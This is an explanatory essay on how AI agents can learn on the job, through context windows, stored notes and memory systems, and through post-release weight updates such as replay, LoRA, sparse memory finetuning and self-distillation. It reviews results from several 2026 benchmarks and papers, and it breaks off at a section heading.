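A model trained only on a maintenance log has to guess which bearings to replace. If its context $c$ also includes a mechanic's note from this morning listing the machines that rattle, it no longer has to guess, even though its weights $\theta$ are the same.

### How experience gets back into the window

Suppose a copy looks after a firm's billing system, and a batch of invoices fails. The copy reads the error message, finds that the exchange rates are out of date, loads new ones and runs the batch again. The error and the fix stay in its context window for the rest of the session, so when another batch fails an hour later, it can load new rates straight away. This in-context learning works without a memory system as long as the window has enough room.

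During a long job, the context window fills up. The software around the model then usually has the model summarize the history, drops the full version and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary might keep the advice about exchange rates but leave out that the fix doesn't work for the Swiss subsidiary, because that exception seemed unimportant at the time.

To keep the lesson after the session ends, the software has to save it outside the context window. It can store records of past jobs, search them when a new job arrives, and put the closest matches into the window. But a copy that searches for "currency mismatch" may miss a record filed under "failed batch". The model can also write notes for later sessions, such as a rule, a map of the billing system or a procedure. Many systems load a short file of notes at the start of every session and leave longer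 documents on disk for the model to open when it needs them.

A model can also save a procedure as a program. After the third failure, the copy could write a script that loads new exchange rates before every run. Later copies would benefit even if they never read about the original problem, much as the car plant's second shift benefited from the adjusted fixtures.

Old records can also mislead. Xiong, Lin and colleagues found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. This helps if the agent handled the old task well, but if it made a mistake, it may repeat it.

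### The cost of remembering everything

The simplest memory system would keep the whole history in the context window forever. Patel explains why this gets expensive in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, using Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. As this model reads, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate numbers for every token, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Training stored far less per token. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so each training token accounts for an average of

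$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits}$$

of the weights. Since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits, a token in context takes up roughly 35 million times as much storage as a token seen in training.

At that rate, about 430,000 tokens of context would need as much memory as the model's weights. Each copy with its own history also needs its own store of intermediate numbers. A copy that read a million tokens every working day and kept them all in context would need about 80 terabytes after a year, and a thousand such copies would need about 80 petabytes. Patel concludes that a model can't learn on the job just by letting its context grow. He adds that people don't learn this way either, since they forget most of what happened and keep some intuitions and general knowledge. He thinks this compression helps them generalise.

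The 35 million is a ratio of storage, not a measure of how much the model learned from each token. Much of the training text repeats other training text, so an average of 0.075 bits per token is weak evidence of how well the weights hold any particular fact. Newer designs also need less memory per token. Patel mentions several and doubts that network design is the main obstacle.

Stored notes take up little disk space. A token of English is about four bytes, so a million tokens fit in about four megabytes. Having the model read the notes takes far more computation than storing them. A memory system therefore saves a lot of text but loads only a little at a time, and someone or something has to choose what to load.

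Patel also presents the case for relying on long contexts. A model may need a huge number of examples to learn something in training, but it can often learn the same thing from one example in its context window. If new employees take six months to become useful, perhaps a large enough window could hold six months of experience. He is unsure this would work, partly because models tend to perform worse when their context is very long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

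### Measuring what a system learns

A strong model may do well on the fortieth task in a series without having learned anything from the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from prior ability by running each system twice. In the stateful run, the system keeps its history or notes as it works through a series of related tasks. In the stateless run, it starts each of the same tasks with no memory of the others.

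The benchmark, published in June, covers six domains: fixing software bugs, answering questions from a database, mapping the radio channels in use, predicting survival from a fictional disease, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each series of tasks has a hidden pattern that the model could not have learned in training. The database, for example, stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, under obscure column names. An agent may run up to 15 queries before answering each question, and the reward for a correct answer equals the share of queries left unused. An agent that remembers the layout from earlier questions needs fewer queries and so gets a higher reward.

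Let $\bar r_{\text{sf}}$ be the average reward in the stateful run, $\bar r_{\text{sl}}$ the average in the stateless run and $r_{\max}$ the highest average possible. Then

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{sf}} - \bar r_{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{sl}}}.$$

On the radio task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored a total of 46.2 out of 90 when it kept its full history and 19.8 when it did not. Its normalized gain, the share of the remaining possible improvement that it achieved with memory, was $(46.2 - 19.8)/(90 - 19.8)$, or about 38%. Using averages instead of totals gives the same result.

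Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in the context window, had the highest average gain across the six domains, at 25.4%. Its gains in the individual domains, calculated from the published totals, varied widely.

| Task | Total without memory | Total with full history | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 5.2 | 10.0 | 12 | 71% |
| Database questions | 6.5 | 15.0 | 40 | 25% |
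| Radio channels | 19.8 | 36.6 | 90 | 24% |
| Software bugs | 7.1 | 9.8 | 19 | 23% |
| Disease survival | 0.58 | 0.76 | 3.24 | 7% |
| Poker | 317 | 340 | 1,139 | 3% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The large gain in sales forecasting probably comes largely from saved data. Each year the agent receives only one store's sales for the past year, so an agent that has saved its files can use several years of sales from all three stores. On the radio task, transmitters fall silent for long stretches, but an agent with memory can still list them. A full history helped little in poker and survival prediction, which depend more on working out a pattern from ambiguous evidence. These results suggest that stored text preserves facts better than it improves judgment, though six tasks are too few to be sure.

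### Full history against dedicated memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than using systems built to manage memory. Their results clearly support this for two such systems. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, but only 7.8% with a notepad that it updated as it worked and 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. ACE also cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the full history. But with Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, about the same as with the full history, though its total reward was lower.

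The series were also fairly short, at 12 to 120 tasks each, and a year of work at a firm would be much longer. A memory system matters most when the history is too long for the context window. The results are therefore better evidence against summarising too early than against memory systems in general.

Notes sometimes made results much worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it remembered nothing. It won 340 with its full history, but only 115 with its own notepad. The opponent's style changed four times during the series, so perhaps the model wrote down rules based on a few early hands, and those rules later cost it money. An experienced employee can make the same mistake, but she can usually remember some of the cases behind her rule, whereas an agent that has kept only the rule has no cases to check it against.

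A system with a high gain can still perform poorly. On the survival task, the same model with the same notepad had the lowest score of any system but the largest gain, because it had done even worse without notes. A firm choosing a system would care about the final score, while gain is more useful for finding out whether the system learns.

### Out-of-date beliefs

The benchmark also tests whether agents can discard information that is no longer true. Halfway through the database questions, a migration adds a column with updated prices for electronics products but leaves the old price column in place. An agent that uses the old column named in its notes will get a wrong answer with no error message.

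Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Szulanski suspected a similar problem in company units with well-kept routines. Stored notes can make the problem worse because the software may show the model the old belief at the start of every session.

Agents also overreacted to new evidence. One revised its forecast for sales of king-size bed frames in New York twice, each time with little evidence. It first decided that its forecast was too high and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that the new forecast was too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 by 2040.

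Another agent didn't use relevant information it already had. It had seen several medical studies before it reached one that lacked some of the usual measurements. It decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups it had to assess didn't apply to the new study and gave them all the same survival estimate, even though the earlier studies contained evidence about what made those groups different.

Whether memory helps depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared series of tasks built so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later with series without that guarantee. Memory often produced only small gains on the ordinary series and on new tasks held back for testing. Memory sometimes made agents worse. This suggests that an insurer whose claims follow a few familiar patterns would gain more from stored notes than a consultancy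 with a different client every week.

### An exam with no control group

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, resembles office work more closely. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an agent helps a team that still uses an old processor design. It lists the bug fixes made since that design, investigates a faulty counter, adapts fixes to the old design, gathers evidence for a security review and finally writes a notice of known faults for customers. The later assignments draw on earlier findings. An agent must pass each assignment before it can attempt the next, and to pass, it must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items.

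Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, performed best of the 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. When it got feedback after a failure and could try a second time, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels of 28 tasks.

These figures don't measure how much the agents learned, because the exam has no memory-free control. Comparing one attempt with two shows the value of feedback and another try, not the value of remembering earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* describes the missing control, which would reset the agent's stored state before each task and keep everything else the same.

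The low completion rate at the top of the ladders doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn, either. With two attempts, the typical system passed the first level of 62.5% of tasks but completed all five levels of only 8.3%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would complete about

$$0.625^5 \approx 9.5\%$$

of the ladders without learning or forgetting anything. Later levels have longer checklists, so some learning may be offsetting their greater difficulty. Without resets, nobody can tell.

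The software around a model made a large difference on the exam. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two programs that manage an agent's tools and memory. With two attempts, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than memory, so memory may not explain the gap. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for testing agents over simulated days or weeks, found that models differ widely in how they use the same software and memory. A memory system that works well with one model therefore may not work as well when a firm replaces that model.

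### Faster starts and similar finishes

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested agents with and without a reset between problems, a comparison the exam lacks. They gave five agents short series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use at different stations. Each agent usually had 30 minutes per problem. In one run it kept its conversation, code and files from earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem in an empty workspace.

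They measured efficiency by averaging an agent's best score so far over the time available:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B s(t)\,dt,$$

where $B$ is the time limit and $s(t)$ is the best score by time $t$. Suppose two agents both finish with a score of 80 after 30 minutes, but one reaches it after 5 minutes and the other after 15. If neither has a working solution before then, their values of $U$ are about 67 and 40, even though they end up equally good.

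| Agent | Final score when reset | Change in efficiency with memory | Change in final score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better ones. Agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

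Most of the advantage came from producing a first working solution sooner, about nine minutes sooner for Kimi K3. Reusing old code could explain much of that time saving. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution, none of the agents kept an advantage. The agents seem to have remembered how to get started rather than become better at research. A faster start can still be worth a lot to an employer who pays by the hour or has a tight deadline.

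Each series in the experiment had only three to five problems, and most comparisons used a single pair of runs. The strongest models did well even without memory, so they had less to gain from it.

Qin and colleagues then tested written notes separately. Agents started each problem in a fresh session with notes from related problems, notes from unrelated problems or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, relevant ones improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol but made their search less efficient. For Sonnet 4.6, relevant notes made first solutions worse but search more efficient. Final results were similar with either kind of notes, except that GPT-5.6-Sol did worse with relevant ones. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

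### Learning from corrections

An agent often finds out later whether it did the right thing, for example when a customer complains or a colleague corrects a draft. Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells memory systems, tested in July 2026 whether agents with fixed weights could learn from this kind of feedback. Their agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, and each request came up four times. All the agents could search about 700 documents on the bank's policies.

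After each conversation, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded. Others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a short rule for that situation, which it could search for later. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, handled 6.4% of requests correctly without memory, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% with corrections. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Without memory, Mistral failed 84 of the 97 requests in all four attempts, but with corrections it handled 22 of those at least once.

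The agents saw the same requests repeatedly and may just have saved the answers. But Tablan and colleagues argue that the simulated customers behaved somewhat differently each time, so an agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also found that notes written by one model helped another, which suggests that the rules contained real information about the tasks.

However, an agent's success rate on requests it was seeing for the first time was about the same as without memory, even though it had notes on most of the others by the time it reached the later ones. It had learned how to handle particular requests rather than how to do banking in general. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request depended on its own rule. Such learning would still be valuable to a call centre that gets the same hundred problems every month.

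The agents didn't always keep what they had learned. In the version with corrections, after Mistral handled a request correctly, it did so again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The feedback was also perfectly accurate, while an agent at a real bank would have to deal with customers who are mistaken about what went wrong.

### What newer models do with notes

Most of the models in these tests already have stronger successors. If training makes models better at using notes, the results may soon look as dated as METR's early finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

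There is some evidence that newer models benefit more from stored notes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which its models played *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players build a deck as they go. Being able to write and reread files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gave only these ratios, so the improvement could have been from a small base. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and in only one game.

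The result seems to conflict with the findings from the research tasks, where the most capable models gained less from memory than Sonnet 4.6 did. Both could be true, because a better model may get more out of its notes but need them less on a half-hour problem it can already solve well. A long game that the model plays repeatedly leaves more to learn.

Evidence on the newest models is scarce. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still had only the original twelve systems, although the company was publishing results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. Epoch AI has tested Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a game benchmark in which a model plays eight times to learn and then twice for a score. It also measures how much the models learn between games, but since September it has analysed those experiments internally rather than publishing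 them as interactive charts. *ContinualSkillBench*, which covers five domains with 100 linked subtasks each, found that working through the subtasks in order generally helped, though the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain.

### Saxophone students

Patel doubts that better notes would ever be enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a queue of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play and leaves notes on what she learned for the next student, who does the same. However long the queue, Patel argues, no student will be able to play well on the first try just from reading the notes, because the experience has to get into a brain. He thinks the same is true of many skills AIs will need at work, so systems that only pass notes between sessions won't do whole jobs as well as people. The argument resembles Polanyi's about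 the cyclist.

Unlike the students, copies of a model already have general skills. A closer comparison would be a professional saxophonist who joins a band every night with no memory of the night before. If she could read notes on the order of the songs, the key the singer prefers and the drummer's habit of speeding up in the last chorus, she could probably play well. On this view, a capable model joining a firm mostly lacks local knowledge, and notes can supply it. Its general skills can improve when the developer releases a new version, which can read the old notes.

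People who take this view can also explain why notes have worked poorly so far. To write a good note, a model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, and predict how the copy will interpret the wording. Developers could train models to do this by having a model write notes after a task, giving the notes to fresh copies working on similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the model according to how well those copies perform. The unrelated tasks would teach the copies to ignore advice that doesn't apply.

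Fitting the notes into the model's context may not be a serious problem. If a model adds 2,000 tokens a day to the notes that every later session must read, 500,000 tokens of context would last 250 working days, even if nobody shortened the notes. Longer documents could stay on disk.

This reply is convincing for facts about a workplace. The larger gains on *Continual Learning Bench* came mostly from tasks where remembering facts helps, and the Fable 5 result suggests that models are getting better at using their notes. The reply is less convincing for judgment that isn't in the training data and that no one at the firm has put into words. Even if a model developed such judgment during a year of work, it might struggle to explain it, as the weapons designer who abandoned his textbook did.

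However, a model's notes can include examples as well as explanations. Fifty photographs of damaged parts, each with an expert's verdict, might teach a model more about which scratches matter than any written rule. The saxophone argument is weaker against examples, but they take up far more room than explanations. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that an hour of video takes around a million tokens, which would fill the context window of one of Anthropic's flagship models. If a skill takes hundreds of hours of examples to learn, a copy can't watch them all again before every job.

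## Changing a model's weights after release

A model can train on examples instead of rereading them before every job, which puts much of what they teach into its weights. This can weaken older skills, because they depend on the same weights that the new training changes.

### Two countries and a shared weight

Suppose a tiny model has to know how many days a firm's customers have to pay. It adds a weight $w$, which it uses for every customer, to a weight for the customer's country, $g$ for Germany or $s$ for Switzerland:

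$$\text{German answer} = w + g, \qquad \text{Swiss answer} = w + s.$$

All three weights start at zero. The developer first trains the model on German invoices, where the right answer is 30 days. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The more a weight affects the error, the further it moves. Since $w$ and $g$ affect the German answer equally, both rise to 15.

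The developer then trains only on Swiss invoices, where the right answer is 10 days. The model first answers 15. Training splits the correction between the two weights, so $w$ falls to 12.5 and $s$ to −2.5. The Swiss answer is now right, but the German answer has dropped to 27.5. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. In a large network, each weight contributes to many skills, and the damage builds up over thousands of updates.

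Stopping training early keeps the old answer closer to correct but leaves the new one wrong. Halfway through the Swiss training, the model answers 12.5 days for Switzerland and 28.75 for Germany. Each day of error removed from the Swiss answer adds half a day of error to the German one. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in language models with about 1.3 billion weights. Larger updates, or updates to more weights, generally made the models learn more new facts but also forget more. When the updates became too large, the models learned less as well.

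Yet some settings of the weights give the right answers for both countries, such as $w = 15$, $g = 15$ and $s = -5$. The tiny model could store both facts, but training didn't find such a setting because it used only Swiss invoices.

### Too few examples at one workplace

An employee who hears once that the Swiss terms have changed will probably remember it. A gradient update on that sentence mostly makes its wording a little more probable, and the model may still fail if a question about the same fact is worded differently. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) measured how little training on a text once improves a model's answers. The model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a set of short passages without seeing them, and 33.5% after training on the passages.

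Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, using Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after their model's training data ended. After training on the articles, about 200,000 tokens, the model gave fully correct answers to 9% of questions about them. Training on questions and answers written from the articles, about five times as much text, raised this to 80%.

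Researchers show the model the same fact in many forms instead of changing its weights more on each example, because larger changes do more damage to everything else it has learned. Lin and colleagues reworded each fact into 64 versions, enough to fill a training batch.

Rewording records gives a model more text but no new evidence. A billing system that fails at the end of every quarter produces four failures a year. A model could write 64 versions of each record, but if all four failures happened under the same version of the software, the rewrites would not show whether the fix works under the next version. By contrast, the medical training set that Shenfeld and colleagues used had about 20,000 examples. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need four years to produce that many. The model might have managed with fewer, but one clinic would still take a long time to supply them.

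Feedback from work is also harder to interpret than an exam answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. "Use shorter sentences" could apply to one letter, to every letter for that customer or to everything the copy writes. If the copy guesses wrong, changing its weights carries the mistake into later jobs.

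### Replay and LoRA

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the developer of the tiny model had kept the German invoices and trained on both countries together, the weights would have settled near $w = 13.3$, $g = 16.7$ and $s = -3.3$, which give 30 days for the German invoices and 10 for the new ones. Training still changes the shared weight $w$, but it also adjusts the German weight $g$ to compensate.

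Replay works well but takes more computation as the model learns more. Lin and colleagues object that it requires rehearsing an ever larger body of data, and that today's models go through so many rounds of training that it is hard to decide what to rehearse. A model that retrained every night on all its records since release would, over 250 working days, process 31,375 days' worth of records to learn 250 days' worth of lessons. Rehearsing a sample takes less computation but may leave out a rare skill. A customer who trains a rented or downloaded model usually has no access to the original training data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a substitute for replay. The model first learns the new task, then practises general prompts with its original version as teacher. This restored some of the lost abilities but not all of them.

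Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. If $W$ is a table of weights in the original model, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables and training changes only those. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 weights between them, or 0.8% as many. Removing this "adapter" restores the original model exactly, so a bad update is easy to undo.

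Freezing $w$ and $g$ and training only $s$ would have solved the invoice problem, since $s$ has no effect on Germany. A LoRA adapter is less selective because it affects the model's response to every input, so one trained on Swiss invoices may also change the model's answers about chemistry. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models trained with LoRA forgot a lot, though less than models trained on all their weights. An adapter also has limited room for new knowledge. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

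### Updating only a few memory slots

To make more room for new knowledge without disturbing the old, Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up only a few dozen slots in each of four parallel searches, so most facts involve only a small part of the table. But some slots, such as those that help with grammar, are useful for almost everything, and changing them would cause forgetting.

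The method therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It borrows a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. The score of slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores zero, however often the new material uses it. A slot that accounts for 5% of the new lookups but appears in only 9 of the comparison batches scores about 0.23. Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main test.

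Lin and colleagues trained models on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested them on *Natural Questions*, a separate test of general knowledge. Scores fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned at least as many of the new facts as the other methods did. It could learn some facts by changing as few as 25 memory slots.

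The models were very small by current standards, and the task was recalling facts, which a firm could also handle by storing documents and retrieving them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and are more interested in skills such as coding, where it is less clear what a system should retrieve, but they had not tested those. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that others had already trained, and again found fast learning with little forgetting. Training all the weights instead taught the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

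### Models that write their own training material

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL on the idea that students often learn more from notes they have rewritten than from the textbook. When the model gets a new passage, it writes a list of the passage's implications. An inner loop trains a LoRA adapter on this material and tests the adapted model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. An outer loop compares five such lists for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best test score, so the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

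Adding implications that the model had written before this practice raised accuracy from 33.5% to 39.7%. Accuracy was 46.3% with implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and 47.0% with SEAL after two rounds of practice. When the model trained on 200 passages at once, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. That is far from reliable, even though Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages because the model could easily understand them in its context window. A firm that only needs a copy to know what a document says would do better to let the copy read it.

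SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. SEAL is also slow, because testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and evaluation. A round with 50 passages needs 250 tests, which take two to three hours if run one at a time. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers about every passage, which few workplaces have for their emails and error logs.

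### Fast and slow weights

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose changing how often different parts of a network learn. In an ordinary language model, the context affects the model's computation at every token, but the weights never change after training. The researchers, most of them at Google, compare this to a form of amnesia in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Their design adds blocks of weights that update at speeds in between. Block $\ell$ adds up its corrections over $C_\ell$ tokens and then applies them together:

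$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{t=1}^{C_\ell} \nabla L(\theta_\ell; x_t),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error on token $x_t$ increases and $\eta_\ell$ is the step size. A block with a small $C_\ell$ adapts quickly and soon overwrites what it learned. A block with a large $C_\ell$ changes slowly, so it may still have knowledge that a faster block has lost, and the faster block can recover it.

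In one test, models read material on two languages they barely knew, Manchu and Kalamang, and then translated phrases into English. An ordinary model did much worse after studying both languages, one after the other, than after studying only one. A model called Hope, which has three extra levels of memory, studied both and nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language results. Hope also did better than the alternatives at learning new categories of customer request.

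However, compressing text into weights can make specific details harder to retrieve. In another test, models had to retrieve one of several items hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. An ordinary model succeeded 61.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a version of Hope that relied on changing weights instead of attention, the mechanism that gives models access to earlier text. A version of Hope that kept attention did about as well as the ordinary model. It therefore still seems better to keep the text when a model needs to retrieve an exact invoice number.

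Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that such models probably just "forget a little bit less." People still have to prepare the training data and design how the system selects which parts to update. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would collect its own data from new experiences and identify the problem it needed to solve. He also warned that when several parts learn at once, it becomes hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Chris Paxton, a roboticist, objected that Hope, with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, was far from practical use. His objection is a little unfair, because the tests on customer requests used adapted Llama models with up to 8 billion weights, but even those are far smaller than frontier models.

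Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the two founders of Oak Lab, he calls forgetting "totally curable." His main remedy gives every weight its own step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

If the step size $\alpha$ were close to zero for the shared weight in the invoice example and larger for the Swiss weight $s$, training on Swiss invoices would move $s$ to about −5 and leave the German answer nearly unchanged. Finding the right step sizes for billions of weights is difficult, and Sutton wants the network to learn them from experience. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, a method called continual backpropagation, because a network that trains for a long time runs short of fresh units to learn with. Adding units helps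 the network keep learning, but preventing forgetting depends mostly on the step sizes.

Javed doubts that anyone could add learned step sizes to an existing language model, because the network would have to learn them together with its knowledge, which means training a new model from scratch. Sutton says they hope to achieve this in the next couple of years, so for now it is a research plan, and the people proposing it are also building a company. He and Liu disagree less than they seem to, because individual step sizes might completely prevent overwriting and still leave the model with no way to select which recent experiences should change it.

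### On-policy self-distillation

A model often does a task better when its context window contains a good example. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to let a model teach itself. The teacher is the model with an expert's demonstration in its context window, and the student is the same model without it. Training makes the student behave as if it had seen the demonstration. For task $x$ and demonstration $c$, each step works as follows:

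1. The student sees only $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
2. The teacher sees $x$, $c$ and the student's answer, and calculates how probable every possible next token would be at each point in that answer.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move a small part of the way towards the student's.

The method is "on-policy" because the student practises on its own answers. If it tends to go wrong at the third step of a job, the teacher can correct it there, whereas an expert's demonstration never goes wrong at the third step and can't show how to recover. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

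$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\phi(y \mid x, c)} \right].$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a billing copy has to choose between running a failed batch again and loading new exchange rates. Without the demonstration it gives these options probabilities of 80% and 20%, and with it 10% and 90%. The divergence is

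$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.36.$$

If training changes the student's probabilities to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by swapping the roles of student and teacher in this formula.)

The same procedure amounts to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs, except that nobody has to design the reward. The reward for an answer is $\log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)$, so the student gets credit for answers that the demonstration makes more likely. This only makes sense if the demonstration improves the model's answers. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with a demonstration. The teacher's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model trained to imitate the demonstrations,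 which should help limit forgetting.

On the disaster articles, self-distillation came close to having the right article in the context window.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

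The indirect questions required the model to use the new facts without being asked for them, for example to say which countries needed international aid in 2025. The high score suggests that the model had absorbed the facts rather than memorised answers.

Self-distillation also worked for skills. One model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in that order, and kept its earlier skills as it learned the next. When the same model learned by imitating demonstrations, its performance on each skill fell quickly once training moved to another. A second test used a model that normally reasons at length before it answers, and trained it on medical answers that showed no reasoning. Imitation lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its answers shorter, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

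Because the student has to write an answer at every step, the method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from its context. On the science questions, a model with 3 billion weights scored lower with this method than with imitation, but one with 7 billion scored four points higher and one with 14 billion scored seven points higher. If this trend continues, the method should suit frontier models well.

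A copy on the job rarely gets an expert's demonstration for each task. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future research. Giving the teacher only an article, without a worked answer to the question, reduced fully correct answers from 89% to 75%. Related methods use information that is easier to find at work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a method whose teacher sees error messages. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes one that extracts lessons from a deployed model's work, trains them into the weights and repeats the cycle.

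### What the student picks up by mistake

The student copies the teacher's habits as well as its knowledge. A teacher given an article may begin an answer with "Based on the text...", and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the student sometimes did the same without a text. Excluding the first few tokens of each answer from training mostly fixed this, though they call it a workaround. As with imitation, the student can also learn a lasting mistake from a flawed demonstration.

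A more serious problem arises when the teacher relies on something the student will never see, such as the mechanic's note on which machines rattle. The student then can't match the teacher, however long it trains. *DemoPSD* (2026) expresses this gap as

$$I(y_t; y^* \mid x, y_{<t}) > 0,$$

which means that the hidden information $y^*$ still helps to predict the teacher's next token $y_t$ after taking into account everything the student can see. Early in training the student mostly picks up useful lessons. Later it starts to learn accidental links between tasks and hidden answers, such as that machine 14 needs a new bearing. That was true on the day of the note and may be wrong by the following week.

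Choosing what information the teacher gets can reduce this problem. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports a test in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints. When a model teaches itself, having only the final answer seems to make little difference. *MASS* (2026) reports that self-distillation can tie a model too closely to the reasoning patterns of the subject it trained on. For a firm, this suggests training a model on the reasons behind a decision and using stored notes for facts that will soon change.

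### The cost of separate weights

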